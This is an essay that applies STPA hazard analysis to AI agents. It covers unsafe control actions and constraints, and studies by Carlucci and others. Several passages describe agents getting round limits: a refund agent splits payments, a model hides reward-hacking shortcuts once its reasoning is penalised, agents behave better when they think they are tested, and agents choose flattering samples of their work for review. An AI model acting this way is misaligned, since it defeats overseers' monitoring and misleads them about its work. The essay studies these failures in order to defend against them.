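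Services Australia could have done a much easier analysis of its own portal. A statistics portal has few commands, and the main one is to return data. "The portal returns non-public data to someone without authorization" is an unsafe control action that any analyst would find, and it covers both human intruders and AI agents. The software maintainer in AISI's test could likewise only accept a proposed change, reject it or ask for more work. In both cases the agent had too many possible actions to list, but its target had only a handful. However, an agent's developer can't analyse every website and software project the agent might reach, and has to rely on their owners to have done it.

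## Do the four types still work when the agent adapts to the defenses?

After an analyst finds an unsafe control action, engineers write a rule against it. This solves the problem for most machines, because an autobrake that can't brake during takeoff won't find another way to stop the aircraft. But an AI agent might find another way to cause the outcome the rule was meant to prevent, either during training or while it is operating.

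### From unsafe action to rule

STPA calls these rules constraints, and analysts get them mostly by inverting the UCA. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives templates such as "Controller X shall not allow A". The autobrake's UCAs produce these constraints:

| Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Provides the Brake command during a normal takeoff | Must not provide it during a normal takeoff |
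| Does not provide it in the landing roll when armed | Must provide it in the landing roll when armed |
| Provides it too long after touchdown | Must provide it within a set number of seconds of touchdown |
| Stops providing it before the aircraft reaches taxi speed | Must keep providing it until the aircraft reaches taxi speed |

Engineers can write a constraint into the software or enforce it physically. For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas suggests a mechanical interlock that would keep the engines running until the craft had actually landed.

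Inverting a UCA works if the rest of the controller's behaviour stays the same and remains safe. That condition can fail even without AI. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown, and a sensible constraint kept them from deploying in the air. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

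The pilots' unsafe action, applying high power with the reversers shut, is an ordinary "provided" UCA. But the constraint on the reversers helped create the context that made the action unsafe, even though the pilots weren't trying to get around that constraint.

A learned controller can also change its behaviour in response to a constraint. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds and must not pay more than $500 without a manager's approval. A customer claims $600. If training has rewarded the agent for settling claims quickly, it may have learned to pay $300 twice. A context table with columns for amount and approval marks both payments as safe. The table needs another column for earlier payments on the same claim. Before the limit existed, the agent had no reason to split payments, so the missing column did no harm.

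With that column, the second payment is a "provided" UCA, not a new type of unsafe action. But the agent's adaptation makes the analyst's omission much more harmful. Suppose there are 100 ways to make an unapproved payment and the rules block 99 of them. If the agent's mistakes were random, the rules would stop about 99% of them. An agent that has learned to get claims paid may use the one remaining way every time, so high hazard coverage gives less protection against a controller that adapts.

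### Training around a penalty

Developers can't write a constraint directly into a neural network, so they often penalize the behaviour during training. Let dₜ be 1 when a detector flags the agent's behaviour at time t and 0 otherwise, and let λ be the size of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λdₜ) ]

An agent that earns extra reward by taking shortcuts can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts and losing the extra reward, or by giving up whatever triggers the detector and keeping the reward. The second option yields more reward under the formula whenever the detector responds to something other than the shortcut itself.

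In October 2026, Google reported a case of this in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

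The model probably took more shortcuts, since features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only counted the terms in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was a small training run and not part of any production model. But the evidence that the penalty caused the change is fairly good, because open discussion stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible.

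All of this fits the existing types. The model's shortcut is a "provided" UCA. The developers' penalty is also a "provided" UCA, because they applied it in a context where it affected the model's reasoning. The unmentioned shortcuts are a problem of missing feedback, because the developers could no longer learn about them from the reasoning.

An analyst could have found the developers' mistake in advance by asking when applying a penalty would be hazardous. Google already had the right constraint, a policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate the reason for the policy. Finding a UCA and writing a constraint against it didn't guarantee that the training system would follow the constraint.

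Researchers are starting to measure this kind of adaptation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. An analyst could use such measurements in loss scenarios that list a training pressure as a cause of the unsafe control action.

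Training can also reduce cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but Google's result shows why such measurements should look at what models do as well as what they write about it.

### Behaving differently in a test

A controller can behave differently in a test without meaning to deceive anyone. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals often broke, although the same pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it stops. The simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than they needed to. Anyone who studied braking only in the simulator would have misjudged how these pilots braked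 in the real aircraft.

An AI agent can also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Researchers who put Google's Gemini in contrived situations found that it took fewer unethical actions when it reasoned that someone was testing whether it would behave well. It took more when it reasoned that it was solving a puzzle or that the situation was a simulation without real consequences. A test can therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, depending on what kind of test the agent thinks it is in.

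Test awareness doesn't require a new type either. An agent's belief that it is being tested can cause a UCA, so it belongs in the loss scenarios.

It does weaken the evidence that an agent obeys a constraint. If an agent completes n independent tests without a violation, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its violation rate at about 3/n. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%. Now suppose that the agent recognises a fraction q of the tests and always behaves well in those, and that it never mistakes ordinary work for a test. The limit on its violation rate in ordinary work becomes

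3 / (n(1 − q))

If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no limit. The tester doesn't know q, because the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

An analyst can add a column to the context table for whether the agent is being tested or in real use. The column shows which rows the tests have covered, but testing can't fill in the rows for real use if the agent can tell the two apart. For those rows, engineers would need evidence from real use, or a limit on what the agent can do that holds whatever it believes.

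### Systems built to change themselves

Some systems are designed to change their own settings while running. Diemert and Weber (2023) adapted STPA for these systems in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and sensor settings when conditions change.

Such a system has two parts. The managed system does the work, such as steering the vehicle. The managing system monitors the managed system, analyses possible changes, then picks one and applies it. It uses a shared store of knowledge about the vehicle, its environment and its goals.

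Diemert and Weber had three complaints about earlier hazard analyses. Most looked for broken components, although working components can also interact dangerously. Most examined only the managed system and assumed the managing system would change it correctly. Analysts also had no prompts written for adaptation, so they could easily overlook some causes of hazards.

Diemert and Weber's version of STPA adds a standard control structure in which the managing system has its own controllers. Changing a setting is then a control action, so the analyst can check it against the four types. They also add a step in which the analyst classifies each adaptation by how much the designers can know about its safety in advance. This classification determines what else the analyst has to consider.

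| Kind of adaptation | What the designers know in advance | Example of what the analyst must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | It doesn't affect any safety function | Monitoring might use so much processor time that a critical task can't run |
| Static assurance | Every option on a fixed list is safe in all conditions | The managing system might apply an option that isn't on the list |
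| Constrained assurance | Every option on a fixed list is safe under certain conditions | It might apply an option when those conditions don't hold |
| Dynamic assurance | There is no fixed list, or nobody can show in advance that its options are safe | It might fail to switch to a safe fallback in time |

They tried the method on three systems and found 8 UCAs for a toy water heater, 29 for a wireless sensor network and 45 for the underwater vehicle. In one of the vehicle's UCAs, the managing system proposes a speed too high for the sensors after one of them has slowed down. In the sensor network, conflicting goals can leave the managing system unable to choose a plan. It then provides none, so the network stays in its degraded state and security staff may never hear about an incident. These are ordinary "provided" and "not provided" UCAs.

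Because the method keeps all four types and every original step, Diemert and Weber argue that it should be at least as effective as ordinary STPA. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test whether it finds more hazards, and they did all three analyses themselves. They suggest a trial in which one group uses the original method and another uses theirs.

Their approach suits an AI agent less well if the same network does the work and decides how to change itself. For example, a coding agent might edit the instructions it will follow tomorrow. An analyst can still list "edit own instructions" as a separate control action, but that action would need dynamic assurance because nobody can list every possible edit. The underwater vehicle checks each proposed configuration against a mathematical model before applying it, but nobody has a comparable model of how a new paragraph of instructions will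 change an agent's behaviour in every situation.

### The argument from the worst case

None of these adaptations has produced a new type, and there is a general reason to expect this. Let E be the set of everything the environment might do. An action a in context c is a UCA if at least one possibility in E leads to a hazard:

UCA(a, c) ⇔ there is an e in E such that (a, c, e) leads to a hazard

An attacker who studies the defenses still has to choose e from E. If any e in E leads to a hazard, the analyst should already have marked the row as hazardous. The attacker's intelligence makes the hazard more likely, but STPA doesn't use likelihood to decide whether an action is unsafe.

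Young and Leveson's security extension of STPA keeps the four types and adds an adversary to the causes that analysts consider. The UCA is the same whether an attacker or a faulty sensor causes an autobrake to brake during takeoff. Thomas likewise includes spoofing, tampering and denial among the reasons a process might receive a command that its controller didn't send, or fail to receive one that the controller did send.

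This is a strong argument that the types are exhaustive. It also shows that an analyst doesn't need to predict how an attacker will adapt, as long as E includes everything the attacker could do and the context includes everything that matters.

### When the adversary is the controller

However, the worst-case rule applies to the environment, and the agent is a controller. In STPA, engineers set constraints on a controller and must make it follow them. They can do that for an autobrake, but they can't be sure that a learned agent will comply.

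If an analyst responds by treating the agent as part of the environment and assuming the worst of it too, almost every row in the overseers' tables becomes hazardous, and the only safe choice is not to use the agent. Listing "run a command" as a single action causes the same problem.

An agent inside the system also has powers that an outside attacker would first have to gain. The refund agent decides how to divide a payment, and so chooses which row of the table applies. It also writes the report its manager reads. An attacker who forges a report has to get past the checks on who sent it, but those checks don't catch a misleading report that the agent itself sends.

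These powers don't make the four types incomplete. The agent changes the context only by issuing or withholding commands, and the analyst can check each of those against the types. The difficulty is covering all the hazards. An outside attacker may never find a column missing from a table, but an agent that works with the system every day has many chances to find it, and training may reward it for doing so.

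The overseer is also a controller, and in STPA a controller relies on feedback to know which context it is in. If the agent produces most of that feedback, the overseer may have a perfect list of constraints and still not know when to apply them.

### When every part of the feedback is true

Thomas applies the four types to feedback as well as commands, and matches each type with a way the controller's process model can go wrong. The examples in the last column are invented.

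| Unsafe feedback | Effect on the process model | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller doesn't update its belief, or keeps its initial one | The agent doesn't report a failed backup |
| Provided when it is hazardous | The controller updates its belief incorrectly | The agent reports that a failed backup succeeded |
| Too early or too late | The controller updates its belief at the wrong time | The agent reports the failure after the original files are gone |
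| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller stops updating too soon or continues too long | A status page keeps showing "backup running" after the backup has crashed |

Feedback that is accurate in every part but misleading as a whole is harder to place. Thomas's procedure allows for something close to this. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors were working as specified when vibration from the unfolding legs triggered them, so Thomas has analysts ask what could make feedback misleading when nothing has failed.

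Suppose an agent runs 50 tests on its code, and 20 pass. It truthfully reports that those 20 passed and doesn't mention the other 30. This is easy to classify, because the agent didn't provide the failed results. Thomas lists incomplete content among the common causes of unsafe feedback.

Now suppose the agent sends all 50 results in a 4,000-page log, and its overseer has ten minutes to read it. The log is accurate and complete. Thomas's list covers this case too, because it includes too much feedback and feedback in a form that the controller can't use. The analyst can record it as a "provided" case in which the agent sends the full log to an overseer who doesn't have time to read it.

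Thomas calls feedback unsafe when it "does not adequately indicate" the true context. This wording covers every misleading report, however accurate its parts are, but the analyst must still decide what is adequate. Engineers can do this for a touchdown sensor by testing how much the legs vibrate, whereas the adequacy of a written report depends on what the overseer already believes, what they will read, and what they will assume about anything the report leaves out.

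Reading the agent's reasoning as well may not settle the matter. In *why do models task game*, which mainly studies the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro, researchers found that when models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often showed no plan to deceive. They couldn't tell how much of the misrepresentation came from an intention to deceive and how much from a habit that produced misleading reports. In either case, an analyst can record the misleading report as unsafe feedback, but a monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of a plan could miss it.

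The hardest case for the four types is a misleading selection. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs and does 20 of them badly. Its overseer asks for the full records of 50 jobs. If the agent chooses which jobs, it can send 50 records of good work, all accurate, complete and on time. An analyst who checks each record against the four types will find nothing wrong.

The types can cover this if the analyst treats the whole sample as one piece of feedback. The unsafe feedback is then "the agent provides a sample that leaves out its bad work", which is a "provided" case. Kopeikin and colleagues made a similar change when they began to analyse combinations of commands, because a combination can be unsafe even when each command in it is safe. Thomas's procedure doesn't specifically prompt analysts to do the same for feedback, so they could easily miss this case.

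Once someone has noticed the problem, a simple remedy is to have a program that the agent can't influence pick the 50 jobs at random. The overseer then has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones, or about 96% with 150 jobs. If the agent also writes the records, the overseer still needs some other way to check that they are accurate.

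## What did the four types find and miss when analysts applied them to AI agents?

Few analysts have applied the four types to an AI agent and published the full list of what they found. The most detailed list comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who in June 2026 analysed a coding agent working inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed that the company already monitored its agents, reviewed their code and restricted what some of them could do.

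The analysts' control structure has three controllers: the software engineer who gives the agent tasks, a safety and security team, and the agent itself. They list six losses, including loss of control over the company's code. They also list eight hazards, one of which is that the company's safeguards don't match the abilities of the model it uses.

The timing type led the analysts to a real weakness. In their worked example, the safety team's stop command comes too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. In one scenario, the team recognises the problem but its own procedures delay the command. In another, the warning is stuck in a queue. Nothing has broken in either case. The public documents suggest how late the command could be. Where developers give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, so a stop command that waits for this review can't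 interrupt the session.

### Sixteen for the people, six for the agent

The full table has 22 UCAs for seven commands.

| Type | Engineer and safety team (5 commands) | AI agent (2 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | 5 | 2 |
| Provided | 5 | 2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | 6 | 2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 6 |

The agent's six UCAs are:

- not writing code when it has a valid task
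- writing code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content
- writing code before it has the full specification
- writing code after someone has cancelled the task
- not running shell commands that the task needs
- running shell commands that go beyond the task

The last one would cover most of what agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's test a month later, but it is nearly as broad as "run a command", so engineers can't tell from it what the agent might do or to whom. The UCAs for people are often more specific. In one, the engineer stops the agent only after it has refused several commands. Engineers could turn that into a rule about how many refusals to allow.

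Some entries may not be UCAs. Nine of the 22 describe an intervention that is needless or premature, or an agent that fails to do its work. Carlucci and colleagues link all nine to the same two hazards, which are mismatched safeguards and an AI working on problems it hasn't been validated for. Needlessly stopping an agent could plausibly contribute to the first hazard, because false alarms can make staff less willing to act on real ones. It is harder to see how an agent that doesn't write code could cause either hazard. The number of entries in a table is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers hazards.

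Nine of the table's 28 cells are empty, including all seven for duration. Most of these seven blanks are reasonable, because a command such as "stop this instance" has no duration. The exceptions are permissions, which stay in force until someone changes them, and shell commands, which can start programs that run for days.

The other two blanks are timing cells, and both seem to omit dangers that the four types cover. One is for the safety team's command to replace the agent's output with a safer model's answer. That command would be useless if it came after someone had acted on the original output. The other is for shell commands, where deleting an old database before the new copy is complete would be an obvious case of acting out of order. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their table contains only a subset of the UCAs a full analysis would produce.

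### Few reasons for the agent to misbehave

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios, checked the results, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general ones.

Only one of the 35, over-trust, explains why the agent might write a backdoor. In over-trust, a controller becomes too confident because of past success and stops checking. Two others explain why the agent might run commands beyond its task, either because it misunderstands the task's scope or because it acts on information that doesn't apply to the situation. None of these describes an agent that knows its limits and breaks them for a purpose. The closest is an agent that has learned to put finishing the task above obeying stop signals, but among the agent's own UCAs, the table links this only to writing code too early or after a cancellation.

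More deliberate behaviour appears elsewhere in the list. The feedback might be fabricated, and a process might act quickly before a shutdown takes effect or find a way around a restriction. But these scenarios mostly explain why the people's commands fail, much as in the model of Barrett and colleagues, where the AI is the thing being controlled. An engineer who looked up the backdoor row wouldn't find these scenarios there. The original 250 scenarios may have included better explanations that the grouping removed.

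### What a second method found in the same company

Carlucci and colleagues also applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to the same company. FRAM describes a system as a set of activities that affect one another, and analysts use it to examine what happens when several activities vary at once, each within acceptable limits. The team modeled six activities, including merging code, monitoring the agent and setting policy, and found four patterns.

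In the first pattern, safeguards loosen together over months. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all reduce safety. In the second pattern, the company upgrades its model overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.

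The third pattern is a feedback loop in which the agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the codebase. The agent reads that codebase before its next task, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it may gradually acquire the same bias. In the fourth pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and then checks whether the code matches the explanation, instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this.

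Carlucci and colleagues present these patterns as qualitatively different from STPA's findings. Even so, an analyst could write a UCA for each of them.

| FRAM pattern | Possible UCA | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards loosen together | The policy team removes a monitoring rule when it has already relaxed review and permissions | Provided |
| Mismatch after an upgrade | The company deploys a new model before it recalibrates the monitoring | Too early |
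| Agent's code becomes the baseline | The company doesn't order independent tests when the agent has written most of the existing ones | Not provided |
| Review anchored on the explanation | The reviewer approves a flawed change | Provided |

The upgrade is the easiest to write, and it gives engineers a clear rule to recalibrate before they deploy. The drift is harder to write because no single decision causes it. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss one bad change in ten, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each loosens until it misses three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through. An analyst who examined each safeguard separately would see it get three times worse, while the system got 27 times worse, so the context has to include the state of all three. The feedback loop needs a threshold, such as the share of tests the agent may write, and nobody knows where to set it.

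In anchored review, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before forming a view of the code, and the explanation influences them to approve a flawed change. The unsafe control action (UCA) is the approval, so it leaves out the explanation's influence, which is the cause. An analyst could capture that influence by applying the four types to feedback. They would then classify the explanation as feedback that arrives too early, and the remedy would be to show the reviewer the code first.

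None of these four UCAs is in the published table. The types couldn't have produced them, because the seven commands don't include approving a change, deploying a model, setting monitoring rules or ordering tests. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the control structure small, but their FRAM model included merging code and setting policy, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to STPA. Still, FRAM explicitly prompts analysts to consider what happens when several safeguards weaken together, and the four types don't.

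A third method in the same study, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks an early description of a system for missing controllers and commands. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents name someone who can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model. Failing to pause a dangerous model is an obvious "not provided" UCA, but an analyst can't use the four types to find it until the pause command and a controller to issue it have been added to the control structure.

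FRAM also has a serious limitation for AI agents. It assumes that behaviour varies because people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent that deliberately adapts to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. For example, an agent could learn which explanations make reviewers less critical and deliberately use them. STPA's worst-case rule doesn't assume good intentions. So FRAM may be better at finding how safeguards weaken, but it isn't designed to find how an agent might exploit the weakness.

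### Controllers with short lists of commands

The types are easier to apply when a learned controller can do only a few things. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The network could command only pitch, roll, speed and yaw. A separate program would check each command and alter any that risked a collision or would take the aircraft outside the permitted airspace.

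Only two types applied to each item in the leading aircraft's position report, which could be missing or present but inaccurate. Timing mattered more for voice messages, which could come too early or too late. The analysis also showed a need for six more onboard signals, including one that reports the network's status to the crew. This was useful, but the plan assumed no adversary and a human pilot who could take over at any time.

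Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, considered a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent emails a colleague to move the meeting and reveals the appointment as the reason. Each tool works properly, and the harm comes from using them together.

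One adaptation of STPA for AI agents starts with what each person affected by the agent values, turns those values into losses, and derives requirements from them. The process, as described, doesn't use the four types. It produced two sample requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly notify everyone affected by a change. The first prevents a "provided" unsafe control action, and the second prevents a missing or late one. So for a small agent, analysts can reach some important rules without the four types.

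The four types might have led Doshi and colleagues to more requirements. Asking when it would be hazardous to change an event soon leads to the danger of overwriting an important one, which they mention but neither of their sample requirements prevents. They limit their method to agents built for specific tasks because precise requirements are difficult to state for an agent with a general-purpose scope.

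### Changing the list

Analysts don't always use the types as the handbook defines them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sorts entries into the usual four columns, but some don't match their heading. For example, the "not provided" column includes a command that was sent but had no effect.

Other papers have changed the list itself. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) widens the second type to "providing the control action or providing the incorrect control action". The six-item checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (February 2025) separates wrong timing from wrong order, and stopping too early from continuing too long. It also replaces "provided" with "incorrect", which could lead an analyst to overlook a command that is correct in itself but shouldn't be given, such as an unnecessary upgrade that is carried out correctly.

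That paper also shows how little of a system an analysis may cover. The analysts studied an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from a language model, they identified 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50. But they worked through the checklist for only one command, in which data scientists modify the assistant's language model or its instructions, and not for the assistant's own recommendations.

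Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, used a list published in February 2026 that drops duration and adds magnitude: not provided, wrongly provided, incorrect magnitude and incorrect timing. They applied it to 100 patents for engineered systems, not to AI agents. A language model finds the sensors, controllers and actuators, the parts that carry out commands, and a program then combines them with the four types. For S sensors, C controllers and A actuators, the number of entries is

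4(A + CA + SCA)

Three sensors, one controller and three actuators give 60. If the language model misses the controller, only 12 remain, but the program still reports a complete enumeration. In the tests, the models found at most about 92% of the components on average.

None of these changes adds a kind of unsafe action outside the two cases of issuing a command or not issuing it. They only change which mistakes the analyst has to consider. A list without duration might suit a system with few continuous commands, but omitting it may be risky, since analysts missed cases of "applied too long" before STPA added it to the list. None of these studies compared its list with the original on the same system, so they don't show which list helps analysts find more unsafe actions.

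Improving the list of types may matter less than improving the analyst. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type, and a language model must fill it with a UCA or explain why none applies. The tool was used to analyse its own design, and its developers checked whether the analyses mentioned eight principles for governing such tools, such as logging every model call. The analyses by a strong pair of models mentioned all eight, while those by a weaker pair mentioned only three, although the principles were in the tool's instructions. The score is crude because it depends on matching words in the text. Still, the results differed in quality even though both pairs had to consider all four types for every command.

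### An experiment with students

The best controlled comparison of STPA with other methods is older and doesn't involve AI. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different technique for each system, and every technique was tried once on every system.

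The two older techniques were fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part could fail. Each group had two hours per system to write safety requirements for the software.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
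| Share of requirement categories found | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA did best on both measures and took the longest. The groups using it spent nearly all of the two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

STPA's 0.44 in the first row is its share of all the requirements the students wrote, not the share of dangers it found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each technique by the total from all three, and the three averages add up to 1. That would happen only if the groups never wrote the same requirement or if the total counted repeats. Three equally productive techniques would each have scored 0.33.

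The second row is more informative about coverage. By the experiment's definition, the STPA groups missed an average of about 30% of the categories that the three techniques covered together. This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's report that STPA found everything the traditional methods found. The students were beginners, and each average comes from only three group reports, so the experiment can't settle the matter. It also tested STPA as a whole, so the results don't show how much of STPA's advantage came from the four types and how much from drawing the control structure.

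### A test that nobody has run

No study has yet measured how many known AI agent incidents a prior analysis would have caught. The nearest precedent, cited by Mylius, is a pilot at Google that examined the reliability of the company's services, not AI agents. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for so little effort, but the judgement was made after the incidents had happened.

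Researchers can now test the four types against the 22 agent incidents examined in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026). Twelve occurred in evaluations and six in internal tests. In three others, an agent got from a training or evaluation environment to public services, and only one incident involved a deployed agent. The records are better for checking unsafe control actions than for checking their causes. In nine cases, the published reports don't show whether the agent could have completed its task by permitted means, so nobody can tell whether a lack of permitted options contributed to the incident.

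A fair test would give analysts the design documents from before the incidents and have other people score the results. The scorers would need a strict standard, because a broad UCA such as "the agent runs commands beyond its task" would match nearly every incident. They could count a UCA only if it led to a specific safeguard that would have stopped the incident. A second group of analysts could do the same work without the four types, to show how much the types contribute.

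The main obstacle is that many analysts have already read about these incidents. They could avoid this by publishing the unsafe control actions they identify for current agents, then scoring that list against what those agents do next.

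## Would a fifth type help, or does the model of the system have to change?

Engineers in other fields have used their own lists of prompts for decades. Some of those prompts suit AI agents and have no obvious place among STPA's four types.

### Prompts from chemical plants and software

According to Thomas, the British chemical company ICI developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) in 1964. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describes a team of about five to eight people who go through a plant pipe by pipe and apply guide words to each one. For example, applying "more" to "flow" gives "more flow". The team then works out what could cause this, whether it would be dangerous, and whether the operator would know. The usual seven words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "as well as", and "other than". Some versions add "elsewhere", for material that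 goes to the wrong place.

*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) adapted HAZOP to software. Its method, SHARD, applies five guide words to each flow of data between parts of a program: omission, commission, early, late and wrong value. Commission means the program produces an output when it should have produced none.

| Prompt | Method | Place among the four types |
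|---|---|---|
| No; omission | HAZOP; SHARD | Not provided |
| Commission | SHARD | Provided |
| More, less, reverse | HAZOP | Provided, with the wrong amount or direction |
| Wrong value | SHARD | Provided, with a wrong parameter |
| Early, late | SHARD | Too early, too late or out of order |
| Part of | HAZOP | Either provided but incomplete, or stopped too soon |
| Elsewhere | HAZOP | Provided, but with no subcategory for a wrong recipient |
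| As well as | HAZOP | No natural column |
| Other than | HAZOP | No natural column |

The process-safety firm Primatech defines "as well as" as achieving all of the intention together with something else. "Other than" means that no part of the intention is achieved and something quite different happens. Both involve two actions, whereas an unsafe control action covers only one. An analyst can split each into two, so that "other than" becomes one command not provided and another provided in its place. But this works only if the second command is on the analyst's list of control actions, and for an AI agent it often isn't.

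"Elsewhere" is easier to accommodate. Thomas suggests adding a destination to the description of an unsafe control action when a controller can send the same command to several recipients.

The alternative lists also have gaps. SHARD has no guide word for wrong duration, because Pumfrey treats each transfer of data as a single event. Analysts using HAZOP look for departures from what the designers intended, so they can miss a command that is dangerous even when the system works as intended. STPA's "provided" type covers that case.

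### Are such lists ad hoc?

Thomas reports that critics of the software versions of HAZOP complained of incompleteness, ambiguity and redundancy, and of the ad hoc way people chose the guide words. He makes the same complaint about how analysts used STPA before his thesis.

The charge doesn't quite fit SHARD. Pumfrey started from a published classification of computer failures, but it had no category for unwanted outputs, so he added "commission" himself. Without it, the list would have lacked the "provided" half of the provided/not provided pair, which the completeness of STPA's types depends on.

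Pumfrey's trials suggest that an exhaustive list matters less to engineers than a usable one. In one trial, a team studying an aircraft subsystem used a detailed table of guide words tailored to each kind of data. The engineers found it constraining and said they would have preferred six general words. They also thought the traditional HAZOP words would have been less relevant and, because there were more of them, more work. Pumfrey concluded that the words serve mainly as "discussion starters". The IEC's international standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), likewise describes deviations as "triggering devices" for the team's imagination.

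Even so, the NSW guidelines state that the guide words ensure the team will explore "every conceivable way" a plant could depart from its design. A few pages later, they warn that the choice of guide words strongly influences whether the study succeeds. That choice would matter much less if any suitable list covered every possibility.

### A purchasing assistant

An invented example shows what different fixes to STPA would achieve. A company uses an AI assistant to buy office and cleaning supplies. The assistant has a monthly budget of $20,000 and its own email account. An ordering program rejects any order that exceeds the remaining budget.

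The analyst lists two commands, "place an order" and "send an email", and three hazards: the company commits more money than it has budgeted, runs out of essential supplies, or leaks confidential information. Applying the four types to each command gives eight questions. These produce sensible entries, such as ordering the same item twice, ordering soap too late, and emailing staff records to a supplier.

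### Adding a type for everything else

Suppose the analyst adds a fifth type, "does something else". For "place an order", this prompts the analyst to think about what the assistant might do instead of ordering.

For example, the assistant could commit the company to spending by email. With $2,000 left in the month's budget, it agrees to rent a floor-cleaning machine for 12 months at $1,500 a month. The first payment fits the budget, but the company now owes $18,000, and the contract never goes through the ordering program.

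The fifth type is logically redundant here, because accepting the contract is a case of providing "send an email" in a hazardous context. It may still be a better prompt for analysts. An analyst who considers when an email would be hazardous will probably think of leaks. Considering alternatives to ordering is more likely to bring to mind other ways to buy things.

This search has no natural end. The entry is also useless until the analyst makes it specific, since engineers can't build a rule from "must not do something else". Once the analyst has named the action, the four ordinary types apply to it. The extra prompt therefore belongs earlier, when analysts draw the control structure. They could ask once, for each controller, what else its tools allow it to do.

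Computer scientists already have a category like this. Pumfrey describes a hierarchy of failures that ends in "Byzantine" failure, which includes every way that a component can fail. This category is exhaustive, but it gives an engineer no particular failure to look for.

### Closing the list

The company could instead restrict the assistant to a fixed list of actions. Suppose the assistant can order 200 approved products in quantities of up to 50, and can send three standard messages, to ask for a price, ask for a delivery date or report a faulty product. A program blocks everything else. Doshi and colleagues cite several systems for limiting agents, including AgentSpec, which enforces customizable rules while the agent runs.

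The assistant can now send only 10,000 possible orders and three kinds of message, so it can no longer accept a rental contract. Because the analyst's list contains everything it can send, type completeness applies to all of its behaviour, not just the part someone thought of.

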